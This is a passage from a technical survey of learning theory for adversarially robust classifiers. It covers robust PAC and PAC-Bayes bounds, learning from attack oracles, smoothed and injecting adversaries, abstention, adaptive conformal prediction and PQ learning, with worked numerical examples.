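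The 2019 impossibility result covers methods that, like adversarial training, return a single predictor from a fixed class, but it relies on a specially built class. Nothing shows that image networks have weak spots arranged in the same way, so the result may not explain robust overfitting. The 2026 theorems also don't guarantee that a vote among networks would do better than a single network. For Dziugaite and Roy's digit network, d is probably at least 471,000 and n is 55,000, so 60d/n is above 500 and the bound is vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds on robust error, the subject of the next section, do not depend on the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting in practice.

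### What the defender must still assume

The learner must know U, because the robust trainer checks every version of every training example. A later section deals with defenders who do not know the attacks in advance. The original inputs must also come from P, so an attacker may alter each draw but may not choose which inputs are drawn. This assumption fits a vandal who puts stickers on whatever road signs are there, but not a spammer who writes every message from scratch and can resend any that gets through.

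Even when both assumptions hold, the learner only matches the best robust error in the class, which can be high. In the threshold example, the best robust error is 1% if the attacker can move inputs by 0.005, 20% if the attacker can move them by 0.1, and 50% from 0.25 upwards. The learner could achieve 50% by giving every input the same answer. A defender who enlarges U to cover more attacks therefore gets a guarantee relative to a higher error rate. The bound on the excess over the best classifier does not change, so it does not reflect this increase.

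Montasser and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which U(x) is the whole input space. Any classifier that gives both answers then has a robust error of 1, because the attacker can replace every input with one that gets the wrong answer. Learning is trivial because the only classifiers worth considering are "always positive" and "always negative", even if the class contains every possible classifier and so has an infinite VC dimension. If 20% of messages are spam, the best robust filter lets everything through and has a robust error of 20%.

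## What does PAC-Bayes guarantee against an attacker?

PAC-Bayes bounds use a comparison between the learned distribution ρ over predictors and the prior π in place of the VC dimension. They limit only the average error of predictors drawn from ρ. How far an attacker can raise that average depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the predictor is drawn.

Suppose ρ spreads its weight evenly over 100 predictors, or voters. Each voter is wrong on 1% of inputs, and exactly one voter is wrong on each input. The attacker may submit any input.

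- If the defender draws a new voter for each input, the result is called a Gibbs predictor. An attacker who has to submit the input before the draw fools exactly one voter in 100, so the error is 1%.
- If the attacker sees which voter was drawn and then picks the input, the error is 100%.
- If the defender takes a majority vote, 99 of the 100 voters are right on every input. The vote is never wrong, even if the attacker knows all the voters.

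Voting can also increase the error. If 51 of the 100 voters are wrong on the same inputs, an attacker who submits only those inputs raises the error of the Gibbs predictor to 51% and that of the vote to 100%. The vote can be wrong only where voters holding at least half the weight of ρ are wrong, so on any test distribution its error is at most twice that of the Gibbs predictor.

The standard PAC-Bayes bound extends easily to an attacker who sees each draw. Whether a voter gets at least one perturbed version of an input wrong depends only on the voter and the example, so this robust error can replace the ordinary error in the bound. With high probability, the average robust error of voters drawn from ρ is therefore at most rob(ρ, S), their average robust error on the training sample, plus the same square-root term as without an attacker. That term does not depend on the size of the perturbation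 sets. Twice the total bounds the vote's robust error. With the KL and sample size of Dziugaite and Roy's digit network, the square-root term is about 0.22.

Calculating rob(ρ, S) is usually intractable for neural networks, because the defender has to find the worst version of every training example for every voter. It can also greatly overstate the error of a vote. For the 100 voters above, it is 100%, although the vote is never wrong.

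### Averaging over perturbations

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the search for the worst version by drawing perturbations at random. For each example, the defender fixes a probability distribution over the changes an attacker might make. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the vote misclassifies an example from P after one such random change. The averaged-max adversarial risk is the probability that at least one of k random changes fools the vote. It never falls as k grows, and

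averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk ≤ robust error.

An upper bound on either risk therefore does not bound the robust error. But Viallard and colleagues prove that the robust error exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of altered examples an optimal attacker would produce and the distribution the defender samples from.

This total variation distance can be close to 1. Suppose every input has a million possible versions, the vote misclassifies exactly one of them, and the defender samples versions uniformly. The averaged risk is one in a million. With k = 100, the averaged-max risk is still only 0.01%, and the defender would need about 693,000 samples per input for an even chance of drawing the misclassified version. The robust error is nevertheless 100%, because every input has a version that the vote misclassifies. An attacker can often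 find that version by following the gradient of the model's loss instead of searching at random. The inequality still holds, because the distance is 0.999999, but a defender could calculate that distance only by first finding the attack.

The bound on the averaged risk looks like the standard PAC-Bayes bound, with ln((n + 1)/δ) as the last term inside the square root. It limits the risk of the Gibbs predictor, and doubling it gives a bound on the risk of the majority vote. Sampling more perturbations of each image does not shrink the square-root term, because perturbed copies of one image are not independent examples.

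For the averaged-max risk, the proof considers each voter's own worst perturbation among the k samples. If those samples include a weak spot of each of the 100 voters, the result is again 100%. Viallard and colleagues also derive a version that is easier to optimise. It takes the share of voters fooled by the worst single perturbation for the group, here 1%, and adds a penalty for differences between the voters' weak spots. The penalty here is 99 percentage points, so the total is still 100%.

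### What the averaged bounds certify

Viallard and colleagues tested votes among decision trees on six two-class tasks. Three used handwritten digits, such as 1 against 7, and three used pictures of clothing, such as coats against shirts. For each task, they trained the trees and the prior on about 7,000 images, used another 5,000 to learn ρ and calculate the bound, and tested on about 2,000.

The experiments used two standard attacks, PGD and IFGSM, which change an image in small steps that raise the model's loss. Each distribution of perturbations came from attacking the majority vote under the prior π and adding 100 different small random noises to the result. The final vote, under the posterior ρ, could not be attacked instead, because the bound is valid only if the distribution of perturbations does not depend on ρ. The bound therefore covers an attacker who knows the prior but not the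 finished model.

The table gives some of the results for changes with a Euclidean length of at most 1. The direct attacks are PGD and IFGSM without the added noise. The bounds are for the averaged risk, include the factor of two and hold with 95% probability.

| Task and attack | Training | Error on sampled perturbations | Error under direct attack | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7, PGD | ordinary | 26.3% | 24.5% | 57.7% |
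| 1 or 7, PGD | against PGD | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 4 or 9, IFGSM | ordinary | 15.7% | 44.7% | 38.7% |
| 4 or 9, IFGSM | with random noise | 12.8% | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| 4 or 9, IFGSM | against IFGSM | 7.6% | 12.6% | 24.8% |
| Coat or shirt, PGD | ordinary | 67.4% | 74.4% | 138.6% |
| Coat or shirt, PGD | against PGD | 30.6% | 38.9% | 76.8% |

The bound is informative for the defended vote on 1s and 7s, and the two kinds of attack do similar damage there. For coats and shirts, the error bound is 76.8% even for the defended vote, which is uninformative because random guessing has an error of 50%.

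Viallard and colleagues argue that their bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees on the usual robust error, because the error under direct attack stayed below the bound. It did for every vote they trained against the attack it then faced, but not for the 4-or-9 votes with ordinary or noise training, where the direct attack caused an error of about 44% and the bounds were 38.7% and 31.6%. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns only the sampled perturbations, but it means the 31.6% bound was not a limit on the error IFGSM could cause.

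### Bounds for a single network

Most people deploy a single network, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a vote over many networks or to a network drawn at random for each input. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes this mismatch as one of the main problems in applying PAC-Bayes to neural networks. Margin bounds avoid it by using random networks only in the proof.

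A network scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Let ρ be the distribution obtained by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every trained weight, and let π be a Gaussian of the same width centred on zero. Then KL(ρ‖π) is the sum of the squared trained weights divided by 2σ². Increasing σ reduces the KL, but too much noise would change the network's predictions.

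The analyst therefore chooses σ so that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes no score by more than γ/4 on any input. The difference between two scores then changes by at most γ/2. If the trained network has a margin above γ on a training example, the noisy one still has a margin above γ/2. Conversely, if the noisy network has a margin above γ/2 on a new example, the trained network classifies it correctly. The PAC-Bayes bound for noisy networks supplies the step from training examples to new ones. So the trained network's error on P is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a correction that grows with the KL. (Leaving out the cases where the noise is too disruptive roughly doubles the KL at most.)

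How much noise a network tolerates depends on its spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A change in one layer passes through all the later ones, which can multiply its effect on the scores by up to the product of their spectral norms. When that product is large, the analyst can add only a little noise, which makes the KL large.

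An attack complicates the analysis further, because changing the weights also changes the best perturbation. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proved a separate bound for each of three attacks. One attack, the fast gradient method, takes a single step of length ε in the direction of the loss gradient. Where the gradient is nearly zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse that direction. They therefore assume the gradient's length is at least κ everywhere, and their bound for this attack contains a term proportional to ε/κ, which goes to infinity as κ goes to zero.

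*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) removed this assumption by considering the worst perturbation instead of the output of a particular attack. The robust margin is the smallest margin over all inputs within ε of the original. If changing the weights changes the margin at each of these inputs by at most c, it also changes the robust margin by at most c, even if a different input now attains it. The best possible attack is therefore easier to analyse than a weaker one whose output can change abruptly when the weights change slightly.

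For a network with L layers of at most H units each and inputs of length at most B, Xiao and colleagues bound the gap between the robust error on P and the share of training examples with a robust margin of γ or less by

C √( ((B + ε)² L² H ln(LH) Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ² n) ).

Here C is a constant, and Φ is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms ‖W‖², multiplied by the sum over layers of ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖². The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer. Neyshabur and colleagues proved the same bound in 2017 for learning without an attacker, except with B in place of B + ε.

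The bound holds for every choice of weights at once, so it still holds if the attacker inspects the trained network. However, its first term is the worst-case margin on the training data. If the defender estimates this margin with PGD, a stronger attack may find smaller margins, so the calculated bound may be too low.

The more serious problem is that the bound is too large. A useful bound would have to be well below 1. For three layers of 600 units, each with ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖² = 10, and with B = 10, γ = 10 and n = 60,000, the formula without its constant gives 36 with no attack and 40 for ε = 1. Dziugaite and Roy had already found that another family of bounds based on the size of the weights was vacuous for networks trained in the usual way on real data.

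The formula may still help explain why robustness on training images carries over so poorly to new ones. Xiao and colleagues cite a gap of up to 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10. If an attacker can change each colour value by 8 steps out of 255, B + ε is only about 3% larger than B, so they suspect that adversarial training leads to networks with a larger Φ. This explanation is plausible, but the bound is too loose to establish what causes the gap.

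### Refinements since 2025

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, return to voting with a classifier that takes a majority vote over random noise in both the weights and the input. Their bound holds for every perturbation within a certain radius of the input. This radius is calculated and can differ between inputs, whereas Xiao and colleagues start from a given ε. The bound gives no guarantee against an attacker whose budget exceeds the radius. Both the radius and the bound depend on the spectral norms, so the paper proposes a way to keep the norms small during training with little extra computation, by making the weight vectors within a layer less alike.

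Graph networks classify objects such as molecules or social networks, and an attacker can change a graph's connections as well as its features. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker move each node's features by up to ε and replace the connections entirely. Changing the connections does not enlarge the correction term, because the network rescales the connection matrix so that its spectral norm never exceeds 1. But it can greatly increase the training error. If two graphs have the same node features but different labels, the attacker can turn one into the other, so no classifier can be robust on both.

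Liang and colleagues also reduce the dependence on network size. A network with K classes outputs only K scores, so at any input only a few directions of change in the weights affect them. They allow more noise in the other directions, which lowers the KL. The leading factor then becomes the number of classes instead of the layer width. For ten classes and a width of 600, this alone would make the bound nearly eight times smaller.

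The usual derivation adds independent noise to every weight. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) allow the noise in different weights to be correlated and show that these correlations affect the robust bound. They estimate the correlations during adversarial training and penalise them, which made networks more robust in experiments with several image datasets and architectures, including vision transformers. The experiments support the penalty as a training method but do not show that the bound is tight enough to serve as a certificate.

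### How much of the guarantee comes from the prior?

The informative bounds in this section, such as the 6.5% for telling 1 from 7, used a prior trained on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that such a prior is the main reason a bound is informative. They prove that, for most bounds in the literature, the best achievable value depends only on how training error is distributed among predictors drawn from the prior π. Two learning problems with the same distribution of errors therefore get the same best bound, even if they differ in every other way, including how the predictors relate to one another.

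For example, suppose we want a guarantee of 1.5% error from 60,000 handwritten digits, with a 3.5% chance of failure. Under this bound, the prior π must give a weight of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. A model that guesses each digit at random would get below that error with a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even if the images were already sorted into 20 groups, each containing only one digit, and the model guessed once per group, the weight would be about 10⁻²⁰, which is still too small.

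An attacker makes this requirement harder to meet. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that if errors under the prior rise, the best bound cannot fall. A predictor's robust error is at least its ordinary error, so for the same prior, the best bound on robust error is at least as high as the best bound on ordinary error. The defender needs a prior that already favours robust predictors, and usually gets one by adversarial training on part of the data.

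The remaining data could then serve as a test set instead of being used to compute a PAC-Bayes bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two uses in fourteen published cases without an attacker, and the test set gave the better guarantee in thirteen. Results on the 1-or-7 task suggest that the same holds under attack. When Viallard and colleagues trained a vote only on the first 7,000 images, its error under direct PGD attack was 2.7%. If the other 5,000 images had shown the same error, Hoeffding's inequality would have limited the true error to about 5%, even after correcting for their use in choosing among 20 stages of training. The PAC-Bayes bound was 6.5%, and it covered only noisy attacks on the prior, whereas the test would have covered PGD attacks on the finished vote.

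*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) raises a related objection to Dziugaite and Roy's bound for the digit network, that the bound is low only because of unstated facts about the data and the training algorithm. For instance, training finds a broad region of good weights not far from where it started. Without these facts, the bound would still be valid but too loose to be useful.

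Defenders of PAC-Bayes can reply that the posterior sometimes contributes a great deal. Picard-Weibel and colleagues themselves give an example with two predictors, one perfect on 500 training examples and the other wrong on half of them. A prior that weights them equally has an average error of 25%, but the PAC-Bayes bound for the best posterior is 6.2%, which no test of the prior alone could have certified.

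A good prior also doesn't have to be trained on data. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds for deep networks with a prior that favours compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept the result but attribute it to compression rather than to PAC-Bayes. The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation, and a defender who only wants a certificate can use the bound either way.

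The critique also has limits. Its numerical thresholds come from a bound that is looser than those common in deep learning, and tighter bounds would place weaker requirements on the prior. The theorem does not cover some PAC-Bayes bounds, including those that use the variance of the errors as well as their average. A PAC-Bayes bound also holds for every ρ at once, so a defender can minimise it during training, as Viallard and colleagues did, and still rely on the final value. A test set does not allow this, because it loses its guarantee if the defender trains on it.

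## What if the defender does not know the attacks in advance?

Robust PAC learning requires a known perturbation set U, but often nobody can write U down. For example, a defender may want to resist every altered image that people can't tell apart from the original, but can collect such images only when attackers produce them. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied learners that can call an attack procedure but are never given a description of U.

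The most powerful procedure considered is a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier h and a labelled example (x, y), and the oracle either returns a version z in U(x) that h gets wrong or confirms that none exists. It returns only one failure at a time, so the learner may have to call it many times. The number of calls depends on a property of the class of classifiers other than its VC dimension.

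### Thresholds and the Littlestone dimension

In a game with thresholds between 0 and 1, the attacker submits an input each round, the learner answers, and the attacker then reveals the correct label. Some threshold must fit all the labels revealed so far. The attacker starts with 0.5. If the learner answers "positive", the attacker reveals "negative", which puts the threshold above 0.5, and submits 0.75 next. If the learner answers "negative", the attacker reveals "positive" and submits 0.25. The range of possible thresholds always has room for another input, so the learner is wrong in every round, even though thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. Answering at random only reduces the mistakes to half the rounds.

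The Littlestone dimension of a class, written lit, is the largest number of consecutive rounds in which an attacker can force the learner to make a mistake. For thresholds on a continuous line it is infinite. If only a million thresholds are possible, it is 19, because a learner that always predicts using the middle remaining threshold rules out at least half of them with each mistake. Littlestone proved in 1987 that, for any class, if some classifier in the class fits all the labels, the best learner makes at most lit mistakes on a sequence of any length.

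### Learning from a perfect oracle

Montasser and colleagues use such a learner to get robustness. The learner submits each training example to the oracle with its current classifier. Whenever the oracle returns a failure, the learner treats it as a round of the game and updates its classifier. It stops after a full pass through the examples without failures. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, there are at most lit updates, so the final classifier depends on at most lit of the training examples. The others act as a test set on which it made no robust errors.

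To reach a robust error of ε with probability 1 − δ, this method needs on the order of (lit + ln(1/δ))/ε examples and lit times as many oracle calls. For a class of a million thresholds, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,200 examples and 42,000 calls, ignoring constants. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a related method guarantees a robust error of at most twice the best in the class, plus ε.

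A second method needs roughly d(d\*)²/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension and d\* the dual VC dimension, so the number of examples no longer depends on lit. But the number of oracle calls can be of order lit times 2 to the power d²(d\*)². For linear classifiers with ten features, that exponent is about 10,000. The bagging results of 2026 suggest a way to use fewer oracle calls. Bagging needs only a robust trainer, and the learner can get one by cycling through a sample until the oracle finds no successful attack, at least if the learner always picks classifiers from the class.

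No method can entirely avoid the dependence on lit. Suppose P produces the inputs 0 (negative) and 1 (positive) equally often, and the attacker can move 0 to any point below c and 1 to any point at or above c. Only a threshold at c is robust, and any other fails on half of P. A defender who knows U also knows c, but a defender with only an oracle has to search for it. If a guess is too high, the oracle can return a version of 1 just below the guess, which shows only that c is lower than the guess. The search takes about 20 calls with a million possible positions, and may never end on a continuous line.

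Montasser and colleagues prove that learning thresholds requires on the order of lit calls, even if the learner knows P exactly. For classes in general, they prove only a lower bound of order log log lit, so some classes may need far fewer than lit calls. No class with infinite lit can be learned this way, whereas a finite VC dimension is enough when the learner knows U.

### Attacks the oracle cannot find

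Someone still has to program U into a perfect oracle, and real attack programs such as PGD sometimes miss existing failures. Against such a program, the learner can aim only to keep that program's success rate low.

The learner can do so by keeping the first classifier that survives enough attacks in a row, each on a fresh example from P. Suppose lit is 19, so the learner uses at most 20 classifiers. If the program succeeds against one of them more than 1% of the time, that classifier has at most a 0.24% chance of surviving 600 attacks. With at most 20 classifiers, the chance of accepting such a classifier is below 5%. The procedure takes at most 12,000 attacks.

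This guarantee does not cover a stronger attack program or an improved version of the same one. The gap can be large, as it was between sampled perturbations and direct attacks in some of Viallard and colleagues' experiments. Montasser and colleagues accept this limitation but point out that their method can use any new attack program to build a defence against that program, without anyone having to analyse how it works.

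Perfect oracles are easy to combine. Given one for rotations and one for small changes to pixels, the defender calls both, reports any failure that either finds, and treats an example as safe only if both confirm it. This gives a perfect oracle for the union of the two perturbation sets. The bound on the number of examples stays the same, and each check takes two calls. The union does not include images that are both rotated and changed pixel by pixel, so the defender would need a third oracle for those. A larger union can also raise the best achievable robust error, just as a larger U can.

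### Learning from successful attacks

A defender who can update the classifier after release does not need an oracle. In another setting from the same paper, an attacker who knows the current classifier alters fresh inputs from P, and the defender learns the correct label after each attempt. At most lit attacks succeed, even if the attacker invents new methods along the way, because Littlestone's limit applies to every sequence. With a million thresholds, an attacker can succeed at most 19 times.

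The limit on the attacker's successes holds only if the defender finds out about each success and updates before the next attempt, and if some classifier in the class is robust to everything the attacker does. Even then, the successes can come at any time, so the first attack on a critical input may be one of them. No such limit exists for thresholds on a continuous line, or for any richer class that contains them, such as linear classifiers. Theorists have restored guarantees for these classes by restricting how precisely the attacker can choose an input or by letting the learner abstain.

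### Attackers who cannot aim precisely

The attacker in the threshold game has to hit an ever smaller gap. *Online Learning* (2011) proposed studying whether adding random noise to the attacker's inputs makes such classes learnable. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) settled the question for a general version. In each round, the attacker picks a distribution, knowing everything that has happened so far, and the input is drawn from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. This limits the density ratio as in distributionally robust optimisation, except that the reference distribution is uniform and the attacker can choose a new distribution every round.

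The guarantee concerns regret, the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best classifier in the class, chosen with hindsight. For VC dimension d and T rounds, Haghtalab and colleagues bound the expected regret, apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, by

√(T d ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)).

They also prove that no learner can do much better. For thresholds with σ = 0.001 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 4,600, or 0.5% of rounds. An attacker without the limit can force mistakes in half the rounds.

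The proof replaces the attacker's inputs with uniform ones. It imitates one draw from a σ-smooth distribution by taking uniform draws and accepting each with a probability proportional to the attacker's density. On average, it accepts a fraction σ of them. With σ = 0.001 and 18,400 uniform draws per round, the chance of finding no acceptable draw in any of a million rounds is about 1%. So the attacker's inputs almost certainly all lie within a large set of independent uniform draws, however the attacker reacts. These draws spread out evenly, so few of them fall between neighbouring thresholds on a fine grid. The learner therefore loses little by considering only the finitely many thresholds on the grid.

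A spammer who resends exactly the same message is not σ-smooth on a continuous input space. On a finite space the spammer is σ-smooth with a tiny σ, but the bound depends on σ only through its logarithm. An attacker who always sends the same black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has σ = 2^−784, so ln(1/σ) is 543. For thresholds, the bound becomes informative after some thousands of rounds. Dziugaite and Roy's digit network probably has a VC dimension of at least 471,000. For a class with that dimension, the bound would exceed the number of rounds until more than 250 million rounds had passed.

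### Abstaining on injected inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) puts no limit on the attacker's inputs. Some rounds are clean, with inputs drawn from P, and the attacker chooses the inputs in the others. The learner does not know which rounds are clean. In each round it answers or abstains, then learns the correct label, which always follows one fixed classifier in the class. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

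*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computing. A processor can save time by guessing which way a program will branch before evaluating the condition. A wrong guess wastes work, and waiting loses the speed-up. The designer wants ordinary programs to run faster and doesn't mind if an attacker's program runs at normal speed.

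As before, a threshold learner never makes a mistake if it abstains in the gap where the thresholds that fit the data disagree. After n clean inputs, the next clean one can fall in the gap only if it is the closest to the boundary on its side. At most two of the n + 1 clean inputs can be the closest on their side, so the probability is at most 2/(n + 1). Over a million rounds, the learner therefore abstains on at most about 28 clean inputs on average. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so this bound still holds when the attacker adds them.

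The same rule fails when the positive inputs are those inside some interval. If all labels so far are negative, any new input could lie in a tiny positive interval, so the learner would abstain every time. It has to risk some mistakes and learn from them.

### When the learner knows P

If the learner knows P, it can judge how much a mistake would teach it. Let V be the set of classifiers that are still possible, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh inputs from P in every possible way. (This ρ_k is unrelated to the posterior ρ.) Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities into one measure of the remaining uncertainty,

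Θ(V) = 1 + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

where β is a number that the learner chooses. For each new input, the learner calculates what Θ would be if the label were positive and if it were negative. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value.

A mistake therefore cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues also show that the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. With β = T, the expected number of clean abstentions over T rounds is at most two. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes, even if the attacker reacts to every answer. The method of Goel and colleagues had limits of about 1,380 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions.

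Thresholds show why this works. If P is uniform and the possible thresholds fill a gap of width g, then Θ = 1 + βg. An input in the middle of the gap makes both values 1 + βg/2, which is more than three quarters of Θ only if g is below 1/β. If β is a million, the learner keeps guessing until about 20 mistakes have narrowed the gap to a millionth. After that, clean inputs hardly ever land in the gap, so an input that does is probably an injection.

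### When the learner does not know P

Without knowledge of P, the guarantees are much weaker. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that mistakes and clean abstentions must add up to at least order √T, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. The example is a tree in which the inputs on one hidden path from the root are positive and all others are negative. The rounds form √T blocks of √T rounds each. Each block shows random children of the next node on the path, and only one child per node is positive. One block, picked at random, is clean, and the attacker injects the rest. In a typical round, abstaining has a 1/√T chance of being a clean abstention, and answering has about a 1/√T chance of being a mistake, so the expected losses over T rounds are about √T either way.

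*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension, with total losses of order T^(3/4), ignoring other factors. Nine months later, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), which is the best possible up to a constant factor. An attacker can distort an estimate of ρ_k from past inputs by injecting many copies of one input, so their learner instead counts the groups of past inputs whose labels the rest of the data don't determine. Because it doesn't divide this count by the total number of groups, extra copies don't dilute it.

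The learner can make fewer mistakes by abstaining on more clean inputs. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, it can limit mistakes to order T^α and abstentions on clean inputs to order dT^(1−α). Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and a million rounds, keeping mistakes to about 100 can mean abstaining on about 100,000 clean inputs, while an even split gives about 3,200 of each. The rates stay almost the same if the learner never sees the correct label after abstaining.

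These results assume that the attacker fixes all the injections in advance. For attackers who react, Blanchard and colleagues give a guarantee only for certain classes, including linear classifiers. With p features and an even split, the guarantee limits clean abstentions to order p⁵√T ln⁵T. Even with p = 2 and the constant left out, this bound is less than T only after more than 10^19 rounds. It is still unknown whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable against such attackers.

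The rule that the learner can abstain on injected inputs without penalty also fits some attackers better than others. It suits a spammer who adds messages to a mailbox. If the attacker instead alters an honest user's message, the learner can still abstain without penalty in this model, but the user gets no answer.

### Averages over arbitrary sequences

Some guarantees need no assumption about the inputs at all. Alquier describes one for a learner that keeps a weight on each predictor, starting from a prior π. After every round it multiplies the weight of each predictor that was wrong by e^(−η), for some fixed η above zero, and rescales. It then draws a predictor for the next round according to these weights. For every distribution ρ over predictors, the learner's expected number of mistakes in T rounds is at most

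the average number of mistakes under ρ + ηT/8 + KL(ρ‖π)/η.

This bound resembles a PAC-Bayes bound but holds for any sequence of inputs, even if an attacker sees the weights and picks each input before the learner draws a predictor. With 100 predictors of equal initial weight, a million rounds and the best η, the learner makes at most about 1,520 more mistakes than the best single predictor.

The comparison is not very informative if every predictor does badly. It also becomes vacuous in the threshold game. After T rounds, the thresholds that fit all the labels lie in an interval of width 2^−T. If π is uniform, a ρ on that interval has a KL divergence from π of T ln 2, and the best η gives a bound of 0.59T, which is worse than the 0.5T from tossing a coin.

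Online PAC-Bayes (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) replaces the single prior with a new one for each round, which may depend on all earlier rounds. It bounds the sum of each round's expected error, given the past, by the sum of the observed errors plus KL terms. The examples need not be independent, because each prior only has to be fixed before the next example arrives. But if the past fully determines the attacker's next example, that example's expected error equals its observed error, and the bound gives no information about the future beyond the observed errors.

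Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, work with models that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. The set should miss the correct label in only a share α of rounds, say 10%. A score measures how badly each label fits the model's prediction, and the set contains every label whose score is no worse than a share 1 − α_t of recent scores. After each round the method adjusts α_t:

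α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and so makes the next set larger. Below zero, the set contains every label and can't miss. Above 1, it is empty and must miss. So α_t never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ, and adding up the adjustments shows that the share of misses over T rounds differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

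With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, this bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 rounds but 18 after 1,000. They tested the method on the volatility of four companies' share prices. A version with a fixed α missed too often for long stretches, such as for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's miss rate stayed close to 10%.

An attacker can make the sets useless without violating this guarantee. Suppose the attacker can always submit an example whose correct label scores worse than all recent ones. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, so the attacker can cause 23 misses in a row before α_t falls below zero. The next few sets contain every label, and each raises α_t by 0.0005 until it is back at zero. From then on, the attacker can cause one miss in every ten sets, and the other nine contain every label. The long-run share of misses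 is exactly 10%, but every set either misses the correct label or contains all the labels.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over the stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, and lists several extensions. One of them, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also bounds the misses over shorter stretches without needing the size of the shift. This bound assumes that the chance of a miss changes gradually with α_t. An attacker who knows α_t can break this assumption by choosing an example whose correct label falls just outside the set, so that a tiny change in α_t turns a certain miss into a certain hit.

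## Can a model that may abstain be protected against any test inputs?

A learner that abstains wherever the training data do not determine the label makes no mistakes, but if the positive inputs form an interval, it may have to abstain on everything. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a learner can avoid this problem if it sees the test inputs before it answers. The learner gets n labelled training examples from P and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, which may come from any distribution Q. It returns a selective classifier, which labels some inputs and abstains on the rest. Unlike the learners in the previous section, it never finds out which of its labels were right.

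### Why the learner must see the test inputs

Suppose the positive inputs are those inside some unknown interval. If the training sample contains positive examples, the learner can answer "positive" between the outermost ones, abstain from there to the nearest negative example on each side, and answer "negative" beyond that. It then makes no errors on any test set.

The hard case is a sample of 1,000 examples between 0 and 1 that are all negative. The positive interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps around them. If the learner has to answer everywhere, an attacker who knows the interval can submit one input from it 1,000 times. Being allowed to refuse helps little if the learner must fix its rule before seeing the test inputs, because any gap in which it answers could contain the interval, and the attacker could put the whole test set there. To be safe, the learner would have to refuse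 nearly every new input from P.

A learner that sees the whole batch of 1,000 test inputs before answering can refuse inputs in every gap that holds more than 31 of them and answer "negative" elsewhere. The positive interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 31 errors, or 3.1%. At most 31 gaps can hold more than 31 test inputs each. An average gap contains 0.1% of P, so refusing inputs in 31 average gaps means refusing about 3% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who has seen the training sample can fill the widest gaps, which raises that share to about 14%.

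The learner can do this only because it is allowed a few errors. Goldwasser and colleagues recall that Rivest and Sloan asked in 1988 for a learner that makes no errors and refuses few inputs. Kivinen showed in 1990 that meeting this requirement takes exponentially many examples, even for rectangles and even when the test inputs come from P itself.

### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

Let ref(h, P) be the probability that a selective classifier h refuses an input from P, and let err(h, Q) now be the probability that h answers an input from Q and gets it wrong. A PQ learner must achieve

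err(h, Q) + ref(h, P) ≤ ε

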